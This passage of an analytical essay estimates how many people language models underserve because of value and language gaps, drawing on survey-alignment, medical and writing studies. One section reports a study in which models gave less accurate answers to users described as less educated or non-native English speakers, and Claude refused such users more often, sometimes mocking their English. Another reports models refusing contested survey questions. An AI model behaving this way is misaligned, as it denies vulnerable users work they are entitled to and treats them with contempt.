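That knowledge can be crude. Durmus and colleagues asked their model whether sex between unmarried adults is morally acceptable. When they told it to answer as someone from Russia would, it gave "morally unacceptable" a probability of 74%, although only about 31% of Russians chose that answer. It gave "morally acceptable" 0.5%, compared with 42% of Russians. *Scientists tested AI's moral compass* (Dolan, 2026) reports a similar distortion in a more recent study. Models overestimated how much people in Western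 countries care about moral concerns and underestimated it elsewhere. An average can hide such errors, since a model's answers may move towards a country's average position while losing most of the disagreement within that country.

It is less clear whether asking in the local language helps. Durmus and colleagues found no benefit in Russian, Chinese or Turkish, and *LLMs and Cultural Values* found that naming the country helped more than switching language. But Liu and colleagues found that switching language improved the match in more than 82% of 240 comparisons. For China, the average score across the eight models rose from 0.812 in English to 0.837 in Chinese, about as much as when the models posed as Chinese people in English. The studies may disagree because they used different tasks. A model that has to write out percentages in Chinese may treat the question as one about Chinese public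 opinion, while a model that has to pick one option may not.

Models with better language skills don't reliably match local opinion better either. Rystrøm, Kirk and Hale (2025), in *Multilingual != Multicultural*, asked models in Danish, Dutch, English and Portuguese to imagine surveying ten random people about a topic. Another model marked each imagined reply as for or against, and the researchers compared the results with real surveys. Google's Gemma models matched local opinion better as their language skills improved, but OpenAI's models did so only in English. Vicario, Bilancini and Boncinelli (2026) found that a model's moral judgements changed with the language but still matched WEIRD countries best.

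### How stable are the answers?

Critics object that a model has no settled opinions for a survey to measure. *LLMs and Cultural Values* reviews evidence that models sometimes favour the first option, and that their answers change when researchers paraphrase a question, add irrelevant text or force a choice from a fixed scale. It also cites findings that the option a model rates most probable can differ from the one it writes, in more than half of cases for some models. This is a problem for the early method of Durmus and colleagues, which relied on those probabilities.

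Some answers can't be interpreted as values. When *LLMs and Cultural Values* asked GPT-4 how important leisure is in its life, without telling it to answer as a human, it sometimes chose "very important" and sometimes "not at all important", explaining that an AI doesn't need leisure.

Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, measured this instability most directly. They put the ten map questions to 12 models, using ten wordings in each of three tones: neutral, friendly and combative. They also repeated one wording ten times to see how much the answers varied by chance. For each model and question they calculated:

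noise-to-signal ratio = (spread across repeats + spread across wordings) / spread between models

The ratio was above 1 in 49 of 117 cases (42%), so one round of questions could not reliably distinguish that model from the average model. Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed its original answer on whether homosexuality is justifiable in 25 of 29 rewordings, though usually by only a point or two on a ten-point scale. A change of tone moved one small model, Mistral 7B, by 2.4 units on the map, which is as large as GPT-4o's average distance from a country in the study by Tao and colleagues.

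Nguyen and Ahmad could not place two models on the map because the models refused to answer some of the questions. Llama 3.1 8B would not answer those about homosexuality and abortion in any wording, and AceGPT, a model for Arabic speakers, would not answer the one about national pride. The researchers had hoped AceGPT would show whether training on Arabic text brings a model closer to Arab values. As developers teach models to avoid contested topics, models may become least likely to answer the questions on which countries differ most.

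However, the 42% figure is weaker evidence about countries than it may seem, because the ratio compares noise with the differences between models, which can be small. If all 12 models gave almost the same answer, and it was far from what Jordanians say, the ratios would be high even though the models were clearly far from Jordan.

Supporters of the method reply that averaging over many prompts can remove much of the noise. Tao and colleagues saw no systematic pattern across their ten wordings. When researchers repeated a question with different random settings in *LLMs and Cultural Values*, an average of 87% of a model's answers matched its most common one. The paper cites work by Moore and colleagues in which large models were fairly consistent across paraphrases and translations, though less so on controversial topics. But averaging can't remove a bias that all the wordings share, and every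 wording Tao and colleagues used was in English and neutral in tone.

Open-ended questions avoid forced choices, but the answers can be inconsistent. When Rystrøm and colleagues repeated their imaginary surveys, the results varied more than repeated samples of real people did. The models with the most consistent answers also matched local opinion best, partly because random noise weakens any correlation. *LLMs and Cultural Values* describes a study by Benkler and colleagues in which an older OpenAI model answered six WVS questions freely and another program scored the text. That study also found a WEIRD moral bias, so forced choices can't fully explain the bias.

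### Findings that hold up

The most robust finding is that all ten models Nguyen and Ahmad could place were on the self-expression side of the map's horizontal axis, from a small Google model at 0.88 to GPT-4o mini at 6.05. On average, the friendly and combative tones pushed the models further in that direction. The instability therefore doesn't explain why models' answers are more tolerant and trusting than those of people in Jordan, Egypt or Libya.

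The evidence that models are secular is weaker. Four of the ten models were on the traditional side of the vertical axis, and Tao and colleagues found no clear trend between GPT versions. The larger and newer models that The Economist tested do mostly lean secular.

No one can say with any confidence which country a model resembles most. GPT-4o was 0.20 units from Finland, but when Nguyen and Ahmad repeated the test, it was about 0.45 units from the position they took from Tao and colleagues. With other questions or another measure, the nearest country could be the United States or Uruguay. "Western" is a reasonable shorthand for the answers, but it fits Chile and Japan poorly, and some models match no country well.

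Cultural prompting usually moves answers in the right direction, at least when the prompt asks for a prediction, but its effect has to be checked for each country. It is unclear why models lean the way they do by default. English training text is an obvious possible cause, but it doesn't easily explain why Qwen and DeepSeek differ.

All of these results describe answers to survey questions. Tao and colleagues warn that they may not predict what a model writes in an ordinary conversation, such as when a user asks about a quarrel with her sister. The comparisons also use national averages, so converting the distances into numbers of people requires individual respondents' answers.

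## How many people hold values far from those answers?

The usual way to turn value distances into a headcount is to label each country near or far and add up the populations of the far ones:

people far from the model = sum of the populations of all countries whose distance exceeds the threshold

This shortcut treats everyone in a country as if they held its average values. It requires only each country's distance and population, but a few very large countries largely determine the total, and the shortcut can count the wrong people.

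### Where the 12% figure comes from

The simplest version of the shortcut counts WEIRD countries as near the models' answers and the rest of the world as far from them. If WEIRD societies make up 12% of humanity, as people often say, the other 88% would be about 7.3 billion people.

The 12% comes from *The weirdest people in the world?* (Henrich, Heine and Norenzayan, 2010), the paper that made the term WEIRD famous. It cites Arnett's analysis of leading psychology journals from 2003 to 2007, in which 96% of research subjects came from Western industrialised countries, which had 12% of the world's population. The figure therefore describes the places where psychologists find their subjects. An early Cognition and Culture blog post about the paper, also titled *The weirdest people in the world?*, shortened this to say that people from WEIRD societies are 12% of the world's population.

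Neither version measures how far people's values are from a model's. Henrich and colleagues left personal values out of their review because researchers already expect those to differ between people and societies. They wrote mainly about findings that psychologists had assumed were universal, such as how people see optical illusions or divide money with a stranger.

People in the 12% also aren't always closer to the models' answers than people in the 88%. Liu and colleagues found that DeepSeek-R1's answers matched those of Chileans and Mongolians, who belong to the 88%, better than those of Germans, who belong to the 12%. And the 12% includes many people whose values are far from any model's. The Economist compared models with American voters, and according to Why Evolution Is True's *More biases of AI models* (2026), all the models were much closer to people who voted for Joe Biden in 2020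 than to the roughly 74 million who voted for Donald Trump.

### Totals under different thresholds

Measured distances are a better basis for a count than the WEIRD label, but the totals vary greatly with the distance chosen as the threshold. *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (2026) scores countries from 1 (collectivist) to 5 (individualist) on their World Values Survey answers. The scores for nine of them, which have about 4.1 billion people in total, are Nigeria (1.94), India (2.08), China (2.55), Russia (2.73), Brazil (2.98), Mexico (3.32), South Korea (3.33), Germany (3.38) and the United States (3.52). The table uses the US score as a stand-in for a model's because several studies found that models' answers resemble Americans' more than most other people's.

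| "Far" means a gap of more than | Countries counted as far | People, in round 2026 figures |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 points | Nigeria, India, China, Russia, Brazil | 3.5 billion |
| 1 point | Nigeria, India | 1.7 billion |
| 1.5 points | Nigeria | 0.2 billion |

China is 0.97 points from the United States, so lowering the threshold from 1 point to 0.95 would add 1.4 billion people to the count. India is 1.44 points away, so raising the threshold to 1.5 would exclude it.

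The 144 survey questions that Liu and colleagues put to DeepSeek-R1 give a similar result, except that the total depends on China alone. The model's six worst matches were Egypt, Myanmar, Libya, Bangladesh, Jordan and China, and China's score was 0.8174 out of 1. The total is at most 370 million people if "far" means a score below 0.817, but at least 1.8 billion if it means a score below 0.818. The scores are far too imprecise to support a distinction of 0.001.

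These two measures differ on whether India or China is farther away. India is more distant than China on individualism, but it isn't among DeepSeek-R1's six worst matches. Together the two countries have more than a third of the world's people, so the total depends mostly on whether a researcher's choice of questionnaire and threshold counts them as far away. The next largest countries outside the West, such as Indonesia, Pakistan, Nigeria, Brazil and Bangladesh, each have about 175 to 290 million people, enough to change the total noticeably.

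By contrast, the countries whose values are farthest from a model's answers may add little to the total. Jordan, Libya and Ghana, which Tao and colleagues found farthest from GPT-4o, together have about 55 million people, less than 1% of the world's population.

The number also depends on the model. Nguyen and Ahmad placed GPT-4o at (3.66, 0.18) on the Inglehart-Welzel map and Claude Sonnet 4.6 at (1.28, 0.39). A country at (−0.5, −1) would be 4.3 units from GPT-4o and 2.3 from Claude. With a threshold of 3, its whole population would count as far from GPT-4o but near Claude. *Fluent but Foreign* (2025) found that a few models' answers resembled neither Indians' nor Americans', and that each group's opinions predicted the other's better than those models did.

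### Countries without data

The latest wave of the World Values Survey covers 66 countries and territories. Liu and colleagues' list of them omits the Democratic Republic of Congo, Algeria, Afghanistan, Angola, Tanzania, South Africa, Sudan and Uganda, which together have nearly 500 million people. Earlier waves included some of these countries, but the answers from South Africa and Algeria are more than ten years old.

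A researcher can leave these people out, which treats their values as close to the models' answers, or assume that they resemble people in neighbouring countries. Assuming a resemblance seems better, because African and Islamic countries are among the farthest from most models. But it is still a guess, and neighbouring countries can differ a lot.

Some surveyed countries also lack answers to particular questions. *Accurate in space, unreliable in time* (Daryani, Bogen and Daepp, 2026) reports that these gaps are concentrated on politically and morally sensitive questions in authoritarian, religious and post-conflict societies. Studies that drop every country with incomplete data therefore tend to drop places where people are likely to disagree with a model.

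### Counting people instead of countries

A country's average answer can be close to a model's even when many people there disagree with the model. The Anthropic model that Durmus and colleagues tested almost always chose a good democracy over a strong economy, while 41% of Americans and 83% of Russians chose the economy. A count by country would class the United States as close to the model and Russia as far from it. But the United States has about 270 million adults and Russia about 115 million, so if those shares still hold, more Americans (roughly 110 million) than Russians (roughly 95 million) disagree with the model.

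A made-up example shows how the two methods differ. Suppose values lie along a single axis, with the model at 1.5. Countries A and B have 100 million people each. In each country, people's scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and the average is 1.0 in A and −0.5 in B. A person is "far" from the model if they are more than 1.5 away from it, which means scoring below 0 or above 3.

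| | Distance of the average from the model | Counted by country | Counted by person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country A | 0.5 | 0 | 18 million |
| Country B | 2.0 | 100 million | 69 million |
| Total | | 100 million | 87 million |

In country A, a score of 0 is one standard deviation below the average, so about 16% of people score lower. Another 2% score above 3 and are far from the model in the other direction. In country B, a score of 0 is half a standard deviation above the average, so 69% of people score lower.

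The totals of 100 million and 87 million differ by only 13 million because the country method's two errors partly cancel. It misses 18 million people in A and wrongly includes 31 million in B. A programme that used this method to decide whom to help would offer nothing to the 18 million people it misses.

Counting by person also makes the total less sensitive to the threshold. If the threshold rises from 1.9 to 2.1, the country method's total falls from 100 million to zero, because B's average is 2.0 away. The person method's total falls only from 63 million to 52 million.

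### How much people differ within a country

The example matters in practice only if people within real countries differ a lot, and research suggests that they do. Muthukrishna and colleagues developed a cultural fixation index, which *Paradox of diversity in the collective brain* describes as an adaptation of a measure that geneticists use to compare populations. In its simplest form, for two countries of equal size, it is:

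index = (variation among all the people together − average variation within each country) / variation among all the people together

The index is 0 if the two countries answer identically and 1 if all the variation lies between them. Suppose 50% of people in one country and 80% in another say yes to a question. Despite this 30-point gap, the index is only about 0.10. About 90% of the variation is within the countries, because each has many people who say yes and many who say no.

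Values for real countries are of the same order. *Social networks are shaped by culturally contingent assessments of social competence*, a study of international business students in the United States, used index values based on World Values Survey answers from 170,247 people in 85 nations. The students' home countries scored between 0.025 and 0.192 against the United States, which means that at least 80% of the variation in each comparison was within countries. The invented countries A and B would score 0.36, so real pairs of countries usually overlap more than A and B do, at least on single questions.

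However, small differences on many questions add up. *Machine Learning Culture* trained programs to tell from people's survey answers whether they came from the United States or another country. Across 59 such comparisons, the programs were right 95.5% of the time on average. Haiti, Egypt, India and Rwanda were the easiest to distinguish from the United States, and New Zealand, Singapore, Poland and Peru were among the hardest.

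These findings are compatible because millions of Egyptians agree with most Americans on any one question, but few answer dozens of questions the way a typical American would. Nationality is therefore a fairly good guide to how far apart people's overall outlooks are. But people usually ask a chatbot about one thing at a time, and nationality is a poor guide to whether a particular piece of advice, about divorce for example, fits someone's values.

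How accurately models represent people also varies with education and income within countries. *Implicit bias in digital health* found that models represented the health attitudes of internet users, better-educated people and richer people more accurately than those of others. A professor in Cairo may hold values closer to a model's answers than a retired factory worker in Ohio does.

### A first count of persons

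The survey data needed for a person-level count already exist. A researcher would find the share of respondents in each country whose answers differ from the model's by more than the threshold, multiply it by the country's adult population, and add up the results. Weighting by population is essential because the survey interviews a similar number of people in countries of very different sizes. If it interviewed 1,000 people in each, one Andorran respondent would represent about 70 adults and one Indian respondent about a million.

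*EVALUESTEER* (2025), a test of whether models can adapt to different users, comes close to counting these people. It places each of about 94,000 respondents in one of the four quarters of the cultural map, based on whether they are above or below the middle on each axis. Most of the models that The Economist tested fall in the secular, self-expression quarter.

Suppose half of the world's 5.9 billion adults are on each side of each axis, and the two axes are unrelated. Then about 4.4 billion adults (three quarters) would be on the opposite side from these models on at least one axis, and about 1.5 billion (a quarter) on both. If the axes were moderately correlated (0.3), about 4.1 billion would be on the opposite side on at least one axis and about 1.8 billion on both.

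These numbers give a rough idea of scale, but they have a serious flaw. A split at the middle always puts about half of the people on each side, so the totals would hardly change if everyone's values moved closer together. Someone just across the line also counts the same as someone at the far edge of the map. A better count would include only people whose values are more than a set distance from a named model's, but I know of no way to choose that distance from the survey alone.

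### From distance to underservice

Being far from a model's survey answers does not by itself make someone underserved. The argument that it does has five premises:

1. The person's answers to value questions are far from the model's.
2. The model's everyday replies lean the same way as its survey answers.
3. The person asks for things where that leaning changes the reply.
4. The person does not steer the model towards a different reply.
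5. A reply closer to the person's own values would serve them better.

Counting the people whose values are far from those answers establishes only the first premise, and the count shrinks with each later premise. If 1.5 billion adults meet the first premise, and each of the four later premises holds for 70% of the people who meet all the earlier ones, then about 360 million people are underserved. The 70% is invented, but even fairly generous assumptions exclude most of the original group.

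The second premise is plausible but not well tested. Some evidence suggests that a model's leanings carry over when a user asks for an opinion directly. When The Economist asked whether very rich people usually deserve their success, Grok mostly agreed because the richest create outsized value, while DeepSeek disagreed because many inherited their money. It is less clear whether leanings carry over when the values are only implied, as in a request for help with a letter to a mother-in-law.

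**Most tasks do not depend on the user's values.** Someone who wants a spreadsheet formula or a translated invoice gets the same help whatever they think about religion. More than half of the values that Claude expresses in real conversations are practical or concern knowledge, such as historical accuracy. This is a good reason not to describe people as underserved on every task because of their values. But a person meets the third premise if only some of their requests involve values. If one request in 20 is about family, faith or politics, someone who makes 20 requests a week gets an ill-fitting answer about once a week, and it may be on a request that matters more to them than the others.

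**Users can steer the model.** A user can say that she is a Muslim, or ask for advice that respects her parents' wishes, and models often have the knowledge to respond well. When Daryani and colleagues asked four recent models to estimate how a population would answer, naming the country cut the average distance from its survey position from 0.49–0.62 to 0.15–0.24. But those prompts explicitly asked for an estimate, and Wedgwood and colleagues found that merely mentioning the user's country moved answers much less. Users also have to notice a leaning before they can correct it. In an experiment by Jillian Fisher and others, described in The Economist, Democrats who talked to a model with a Republican bias became much more likely to take Republican positions, especially if nobody had told them about the bias.

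Steering by nationality also moves some people further from the model's answers. In the example with countries A and B, if the model answers with each country's average instead of its default, the number of people more than 1.5 away falls from 87 million to 27 million. But about 11 million people who were near the default are now far away, mostly people in B whose values are unusual there, as a secular woman's might be in a religious country. Asking users about their own values would avoid this, though it takes more effort and raises privacy questions.

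**People may not want their views mirrored.** A man may ask about a quarrel with his wife because he wants to hear another side. A teenager may want advice that her village would not give. Matching local opinion can also conflict with people's rights, so *Should LLMs Be WEIRD?*, by Zhou, Constantinides and Quercia, checked five models' answers against human rights principles as well as the values of WEIRD countries. A model that repeated a majority's view of what wives owe their husbands would score well on value distance but could serve many wives badly.

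The best reply is that a model's answers can take someone's values seriously without endorsing them. The grieving man in Texas needs answers that include faith as a possible source of comfort, but they don't have to affirm his beliefs. On this view, a person is underserved when the model presents one outlook as the neutral answer. This supports offering several perspectives, or asking a question first, rather than copying the average opinion of the user's country. Value distance would then be the wrong measure, because a model's survey answers could all be far from a user's while its responses to her still treated her views fairly.

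Evidence about which replies people prefer is limited. Zhang and colleagues found wide disagreement within each of five countries, which suggests that a single default leaves many people with a reply they would not have chosen. But this disagreement doesn't show that the people who dislike a model's replies are those whose World Values Survey answers are far from the model's. Researchers could test that by having the same people take the survey and rate real replies. If ratings hardly fell with distance, counts based on distance would be a poor measure of how many people are underserved.

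### Combining the value and language groups

Some people speak a poorly served language, some hold values far from a model's, and some do both. If L is the number in the language group, V the number in the value group and W the whole population, then:

larger of L and V ≤ people in at least one group ≤ smaller of (L + V) and W

The total is smallest when one group lies entirely inside the other. It is largest when the groups overlap as little as possible, but it can't exceed the population. All three numbers must have the same base. The World Values Survey interviews adults, so the earlier language estimates of 1 billion and 4 billion people are roughly converted to adults below.

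| Definitions | Language group | Value group | Fewest in at least one | Most in at least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict: models clearly lag; opposite side on both axes | 0.6 billion | 1.5 billion | 1.5 billion | 2.1 billion |
| Loose: models lag or evidence is thin; opposite side on at least one axis | 2.8 billion | 4.4 billion | 4.4 billion | 5.9 billion |

In the loose case, the two groups add up to 7.2 billion, which is more than the 5.9 billion adults in the world, so at least 1.3 billion adults must be in both.

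The true totals are probably nearer the lower ends of these ranges, because both problems tend to be worse in poorer countries, as Atari and colleagues found for values. Jordan and Iceland are exceptions. Models do well on exams in Arabic, but Jordan is the country with values farthest from GPT-4o's answers. Iceland is among the countries with values closest to GPT-4 Turbo's answers, even though little text is available in Icelandic.

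The World Values Survey also asks people which language they speak at home, so a researcher could measure the overlap directly instead of bounding it. The result would still miss some of the people most relevant to this question, because the survey translates its questionnaire only into languages that at least 15% of a country's people speak as a first language, though some countries add others. In India, the latest questionnaire was available in Bengali, English, Hindi, Marathi, Punjabi and Telugu. An Odia speaker who knew none of these languages could not have taken part without an interpreter.

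## How much do underserved people lose, and how large does that make the problem?

A headcount counts everyone below the threshold equally, whether they get slightly awkward answers or answers they cannot use. Judging the size of the problem also requires knowing how much each person loses. Most studies measure the quality of answers rather than what happens to the people who rely on them, so any estimate of that loss involves a good deal of guesswork.

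### Medical answers

*HealMed* (2026) is a set of 1,000 medical questions in nine languages. Two bilingual medical experts checked every translation, so a low score is less likely to reflect a bad translation. Fourteen models answered multiple-choice questions and judged whether one clinical statement followed from another. Ten models also wrote free answers, which another model scored from 1 to 5.

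| Language | Average accuracy compared with English | Free answers scoring below 3 |
|---|---|---|
| English | | 10% |
| Thai | 6 points lower | 23% |
| Swahili | 15 points lower | 47% |
| Zulu | 29 points lower | 60% |

These averages combine strong and weak models, whose gaps between languages differ widely. The five proprietary models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.8, were 1.9 to 5.5 points less accurate in Thai, Swahili and Zulu than in the six languages with more data. The gap was 26.8 points for Qwen2.5-72B, an open model, and 13.6 to 20.8 points for three models built for medicine. A Zulu speaker who asks a leading chatbot about a rash may therefore lose little, but if her clinic runs a free model on its own computers, she could get an answer that is wrong or partly in another language.

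Losses are smaller among languages with plenty of text. In *Prompting language influences diagnostic reasoning and accuracy of large language models* (Bazoge, Corvellec and colleagues, 2026), two doctors scored five models' diagnoses of 180 patient descriptions in English and French. Four models scored 0.37 to 0.91 points lower in French on an 18-point scale, while OpenAI's o3 showed no overall difference. The four lost points mostly for poorer reasoning, such as leaving out other possible illnesses, and only one model was significantly worse at the final diagnosis. In *Consistent performance of large language models in rare disease diagnosis*, GPT-4o did about equally well on 4,917 cases in ten languages, each making up at least about 1% of Common Crawl.

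Questions from practising health workers better reflect everyday use. For *Large language models for frontline healthcare support in low-resource settings*, Rutunda, Williams and colleagues (2026) asked 101 community health workers in Rwanda to record questions in Kinyarwanda about typical patients. Experts rated answers from five models and local clinicians on 11 measures, each scored out of 5. Four of the models scored an average of 0.15 points lower in Kinyarwanda than in English. The fifth, Meditron-70B, produced nothing usable in Kinyarwanda. The experts rated different questions in each language, so differences in difficulty may explain part of the 0.15-point gap.

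Models can also make different kinds of mistakes in different languages. *Large Language Model Chatbot Responses to Cancer Survivorship Questions in Hong Kong* found that English answers tended to mention services that didn't fit the local health system, while Traditional Chinese answers recommended unproven additional treatments. *Perspectives on Cross-Lingual Consistency in LLMs for Medical Questions* (2026) describes work by Xu and Hu in which two models underestimated the severity of depression in Chinese relative to English, so a person with serious depression might get reassurance when they need a doctor.

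However, a model's answers can differ between languages without being worse in any of them. *Perspectives on Cross-Lingual Consistency* contrasts researchers who expect the same medical answer in every language with those who want answers to suit where the user lives. A patient in Hong Kong needs to hear about clinics in Hong Kong, so a study that counts every difference as a failure will overstate the loss.

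Outside medicine, *Language Models Entangle Language and Culture* (2026) found consistently worse answers in Hindi, Swahili and Hebrew than in English, Chinese and Brazilian Portuguese. A model scored the answers, so the researchers checked whether it gave higher scores to answers just for being in English. English answers translated into Hindi still scored higher than Hindi answers translated into English, which suggests that the Hindi answers really were worse.

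### Changed writing and worse treatment

Some losses concern how people write rather than whether they get correct information. In *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024) asked 60 Indians and 58 Americans to write four short texts in English: pieces on a favourite food, a public figure and a festival, and an email asking the boss for leave. Just over half saw suggestions from GPT-4o as they typed.

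The first food the AI suggested was always pizza or sushi, and the first festival was always Christmas. Indians who wrote about Diwali without AI often described its religious meaning and rituals, while those who used it tended to write more generally about sweets, gifts and family gatherings.

On a scale where identical texts score 1, the average similarity between Indian and American texts rose from 0.48 without AI suggestions to 0.54 with them. The suggestions moved Indian writing towards American writing more than the reverse. A program that guessed each writer's country was right 91% of the time without the suggestions and 84% with them. For the emails alone, its accuracy fell from 83% to 60%, although there were only 118 emails.

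Agarwal and colleagues conclude that the tool improved efficiency more for Americans than for Indians, but the time measurements don't clearly show this. Indians finished 35% faster with AI and Americans 30% faster, a difference that could easily be chance. Americans did gain more from each suggestion they accepted. The Indian writers saved about a minute and a half per text but lost some of what made their writing distinctive. The experiment did not measure whether they minded or whether the change lasted after they stopped using the tool.

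A model may also give worse answers because of information it has about the user. In *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024) put a short user biography before each of about 1,800 multiple-choice questions in English. On a test of common misconceptions, GPT-4, Claude Opus and Llama 3 8B were all less accurate when the biography described someone with little education or a non-native speaker of English. Claude refused to answer less educated foreign users almost 11% of the time, compared with 3.6% when there was no biography, and some of its refusals mocked the user's English.

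These models are old, so the percentages are a poor guide to current models. Poole-Dayan and colleagues acknowledge that the biographies they generated were stereotyped, and few people introduce themselves this way. The finding still matters for chatbots that remember earlier conversations, because they can gather similar details about users over time.

### People who use AI less

The people who lose most may be those who don't use AI because it works badly in their language. *How Early Adopters Used Generative AI Worldwide* (Daepp and Slaughter, 2026) examined 686,722 conversations that regular users of Microsoft's free Copilot chatbot had in 2024. In Africa and much of Asia, the share of users who mainly used English was larger than the estimated share of the population who know it. African languages hardly appeared. Early users were probably better educated than their neighbours, so many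 would have known English anyway. But the pattern also fits the adoption shortfall of about 20% that Misra and colleagues estimated for countries whose main language has little data.

Schoolwork was the most common use in most countries, especially poorer ones. A pupil who doesn't know enough English may therefore miss homework help that her classmates get. Daepp and Slaughter add that models are safer in some languages than in others, which could expose some new users to more harm.

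If poor language support keeps people from using AI, use should rise where models improve in the local language. Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) reports that 12 of the 15 economies where use had grown fastest since June 2025 were in Asia. The number of users grew by 43% in South Korea, 36% in Thailand and 34% in Japan. Microsoft attributes part of this growth to better performance in local languages. On one difficult exam, for example, GPT-5 scored 87% in Japanese and 85% in English.

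The share of working-age people who use AI kept rising in the second quarter of 2026, from 37.1% to 40.6% in South Korea and from 22.5% to 24.7% in Japan, according to IT之家's *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026).

Language is one of several plausible causes. Microsoft's *Global AI adoption in 2025* also credited government policy and popular consumer features for South Korea's rise. The 2026 report mentions widespread smartphones and positive attitudes to AI elsewhere in Asia. It illustrates models' improvement in languages with an exam in 14 languages, but these include a main language of only two of the 12 Asian economies, South Korea and Japan. El Salvador is also among the 15, although models have handled Spanish well for years.

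Ranking countries by percentage growth also favours those that started low. InfoQuest's *Microsoft เผยการใช้ Gen AI ทั่วโลกเพิ่มต่อเนื่อง* (2026) puts Thailand's share at 12.4% in the first quarter, which implies about 9.1% in the first half of 2025. Norway's share rose by the same 3.3 percentage points over the period, but Norway is not on the list because it started at 45.3%.

All of these figures come from Microsoft's own data. Misra, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Diffusion*, describe the basic calculation:

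share using AI = share of Microsoft users who use AI × share of people with a computer × adjustment for phones

The first number comes mainly from Windows computers whose owners let Microsoft collect usage data. In countries where few owners agree, the researchers move the estimate towards the world average. To adjust for phones, they assume that people split their AI use between phones and computers the same way they split their web use. If people in Thailand or Cambodia increasingly use chatbots on phones, the estimates could miss much of the change. Misra, Wang and colleagues also warn that data are limited for Iran and Russia, two of the 15 fastest-growing economies.

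### From individual losses to scale

People who compare global problems, particularly in the effective altruism movement, often judge each one by its scale, its neglectedness and its tractability. Neglectedness means how few resources already go to the problem, and tractability means how much good extra effort would do. Scale is how much better off the world would be without the problem. For a problem that makes many people worse off, it can take this form:

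scale = people × loss per person per year × years

The loss is a fraction of a year's wellbeing, so the result is in life-years. A person who loses 10% of their wellbeing for ten years counts as losing one life-year. Health economists use a similar unit, the quality-adjusted life-year, to compare treatments that extend life with treatments that improve it.

Here is an invented illustration. Suppose the 2.3 billion speakers of languages with little data each lose 0.5% of a year's wellbeing, every year for ten years:

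2.3 billion × 0.005 × 10 = 115 million life-years

Compare this with a 1% chance, over the same ten years, of a catastrophe that kills one billion people who would each have lived another 35 years:

0.01 × 1 billion × 35 = 350 million life-years

The catastrophe's total loss, multiplied by its probability, is about three times the loss to underserved people. The two would be equal if underserved people lost about 1.5% of a year's wellbeing, or if the chance of the catastrophe were about 0.33%.

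The next table shows how the ten-year total depends on the two least certain numbers. The figures of 1 billion and 4 billion people are the low and high estimates based on exam results in different languages.

| Loss per person per year | Same loss in hours | 1 billion people | 2.3 billion people | 4 billion people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 4 | 5 million | 11.5 million | 20 million |
| 0.5% | 44 | 50 million | 115 million | 200 million |
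| 1.5% | 131 | 150 million | 345 million | 600 million |
| 5% | 438 | 500 million | 1.15 billion | 2 billion |

The total varies by a factor of four between the smallest and largest headcounts, but by a factor of 100 between the smallest and largest estimates of loss per person. Current evidence can't easily rule out much of that wider range, so better evidence about the loss per person would improve the estimate of scale more than a better headcount would.

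Where money does the most good depends on how much it would reduce each problem, as well as on each problem's scale. Suppose, again for illustration, that a billion dollars spent on language data would remove a tenth of the loss, or 11.5 million life-years. The same amount spent on preventing the catastrophe would do as much good if it reduced the probability from 1% to about 0.97%. Both effects are hard to predict.

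### Is a loss of 0.5% realistic?

A loss of 0.5% is about 44 hours a year. If a good chatbot saves a regular user one hour a week, and each saved hour is worth a full hour of life, then someone who gets nothing from the chatbot loses 52 hours a year, or about 0.6%. Someone who gets four fifths of the benefit loses about 10 hours, or 0.12%. A 0.5% loss therefore seems reasonable for a would-be regular user who gets no benefit from models, but too high for someone who gets somewhat worse answers.

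It is also too high as an average for all 2.3 billion people, because many of them are children, are offline, or wouldn't use a chatbot much. Only 18.8% of the world's working-age people use AI. If one in five of the 2.3 billion would be regular users and models failed all of those users completely, the average loss across the 2.3 billion would be about 0.12%, and the ten-year total would fall from 115 million life-years to about 27 million.

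People could lose health benefits as well as saved time. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI advice improves patients' health. The trial randomly assigned 103 clinical officers in Kenya to two groups, one of which had a model check their notes and suggest changes. Of 9,691 patients enrolled, treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of those whose officers had AI advice and 2.0% of the others. But after adjusting for differences between clinics and officers, the best estimate was five fewer failures per 1,000 patients with AI, with a range from 13 fewer to one more, so the true effect could be zero.

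For someone who visits a clinic twice a year, five fewer treatment failures per 1,000 visits means 0.01 fewer failures a year. If each failure takes away the equivalent of a week of life, someone without the AI loses about 0.02% of a year. With 13 fewer failures per 1,000 visits, the loss would still be only 0.05%, so treatment failures of this kind can't account for a loss of 0.5%.

A very small effect on deaths could matter more than all the saved time. Six patients died during the trial, or about one in 1,600. If AI advice prevented a tenth of such deaths, and each death prevented added 40 years of life, a person who visits twice a year would gain an average of about 0.5% of a year of life from each year's visits. The trial was far too small to detect such an effect. Agweyu and colleagues mention calculations suggesting that detecting modest differences in such rare events would take more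 than 100,000 patients.

The ten-year assumption is also uncertain. If the loss shrank steadily to zero over ten years as models improved, the original total would halve to about 58 million life-years. Recent progress in languages with little data makes some decline likely. But AI is also becoming more useful, so missing 10% of its benefit in 2032 could be a larger loss than missing 30% today.

### Do many small losses add up to a large one?

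The formula treats 200 people who each lose 0.5% of a year as equal to one person who loses a whole year. Some philosophers reject this. In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), T. M. Scanlon imagines a technician trapped under equipment at a television station during a World Cup match. Rescuing him now would interrupt the broadcast, but waiting until the match ends would leave him in severe pain for an hour. Scanlon argues that the station should rescue him at once, however many viewers would miss part of the match.

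On this view, a slightly worse chatbot for billions of people could never outweigh early death for many. The main objection is that ignoring small effects can excuse terrible results. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit imagines a thousand torturers who each press a button that makes a thousand victims' pain imperceptibly worse. Together, the presses cause agony. A developer who reasons that each badly translated sentence hardly matters could make the same mistake, especially when the same person reads hundreds of them.

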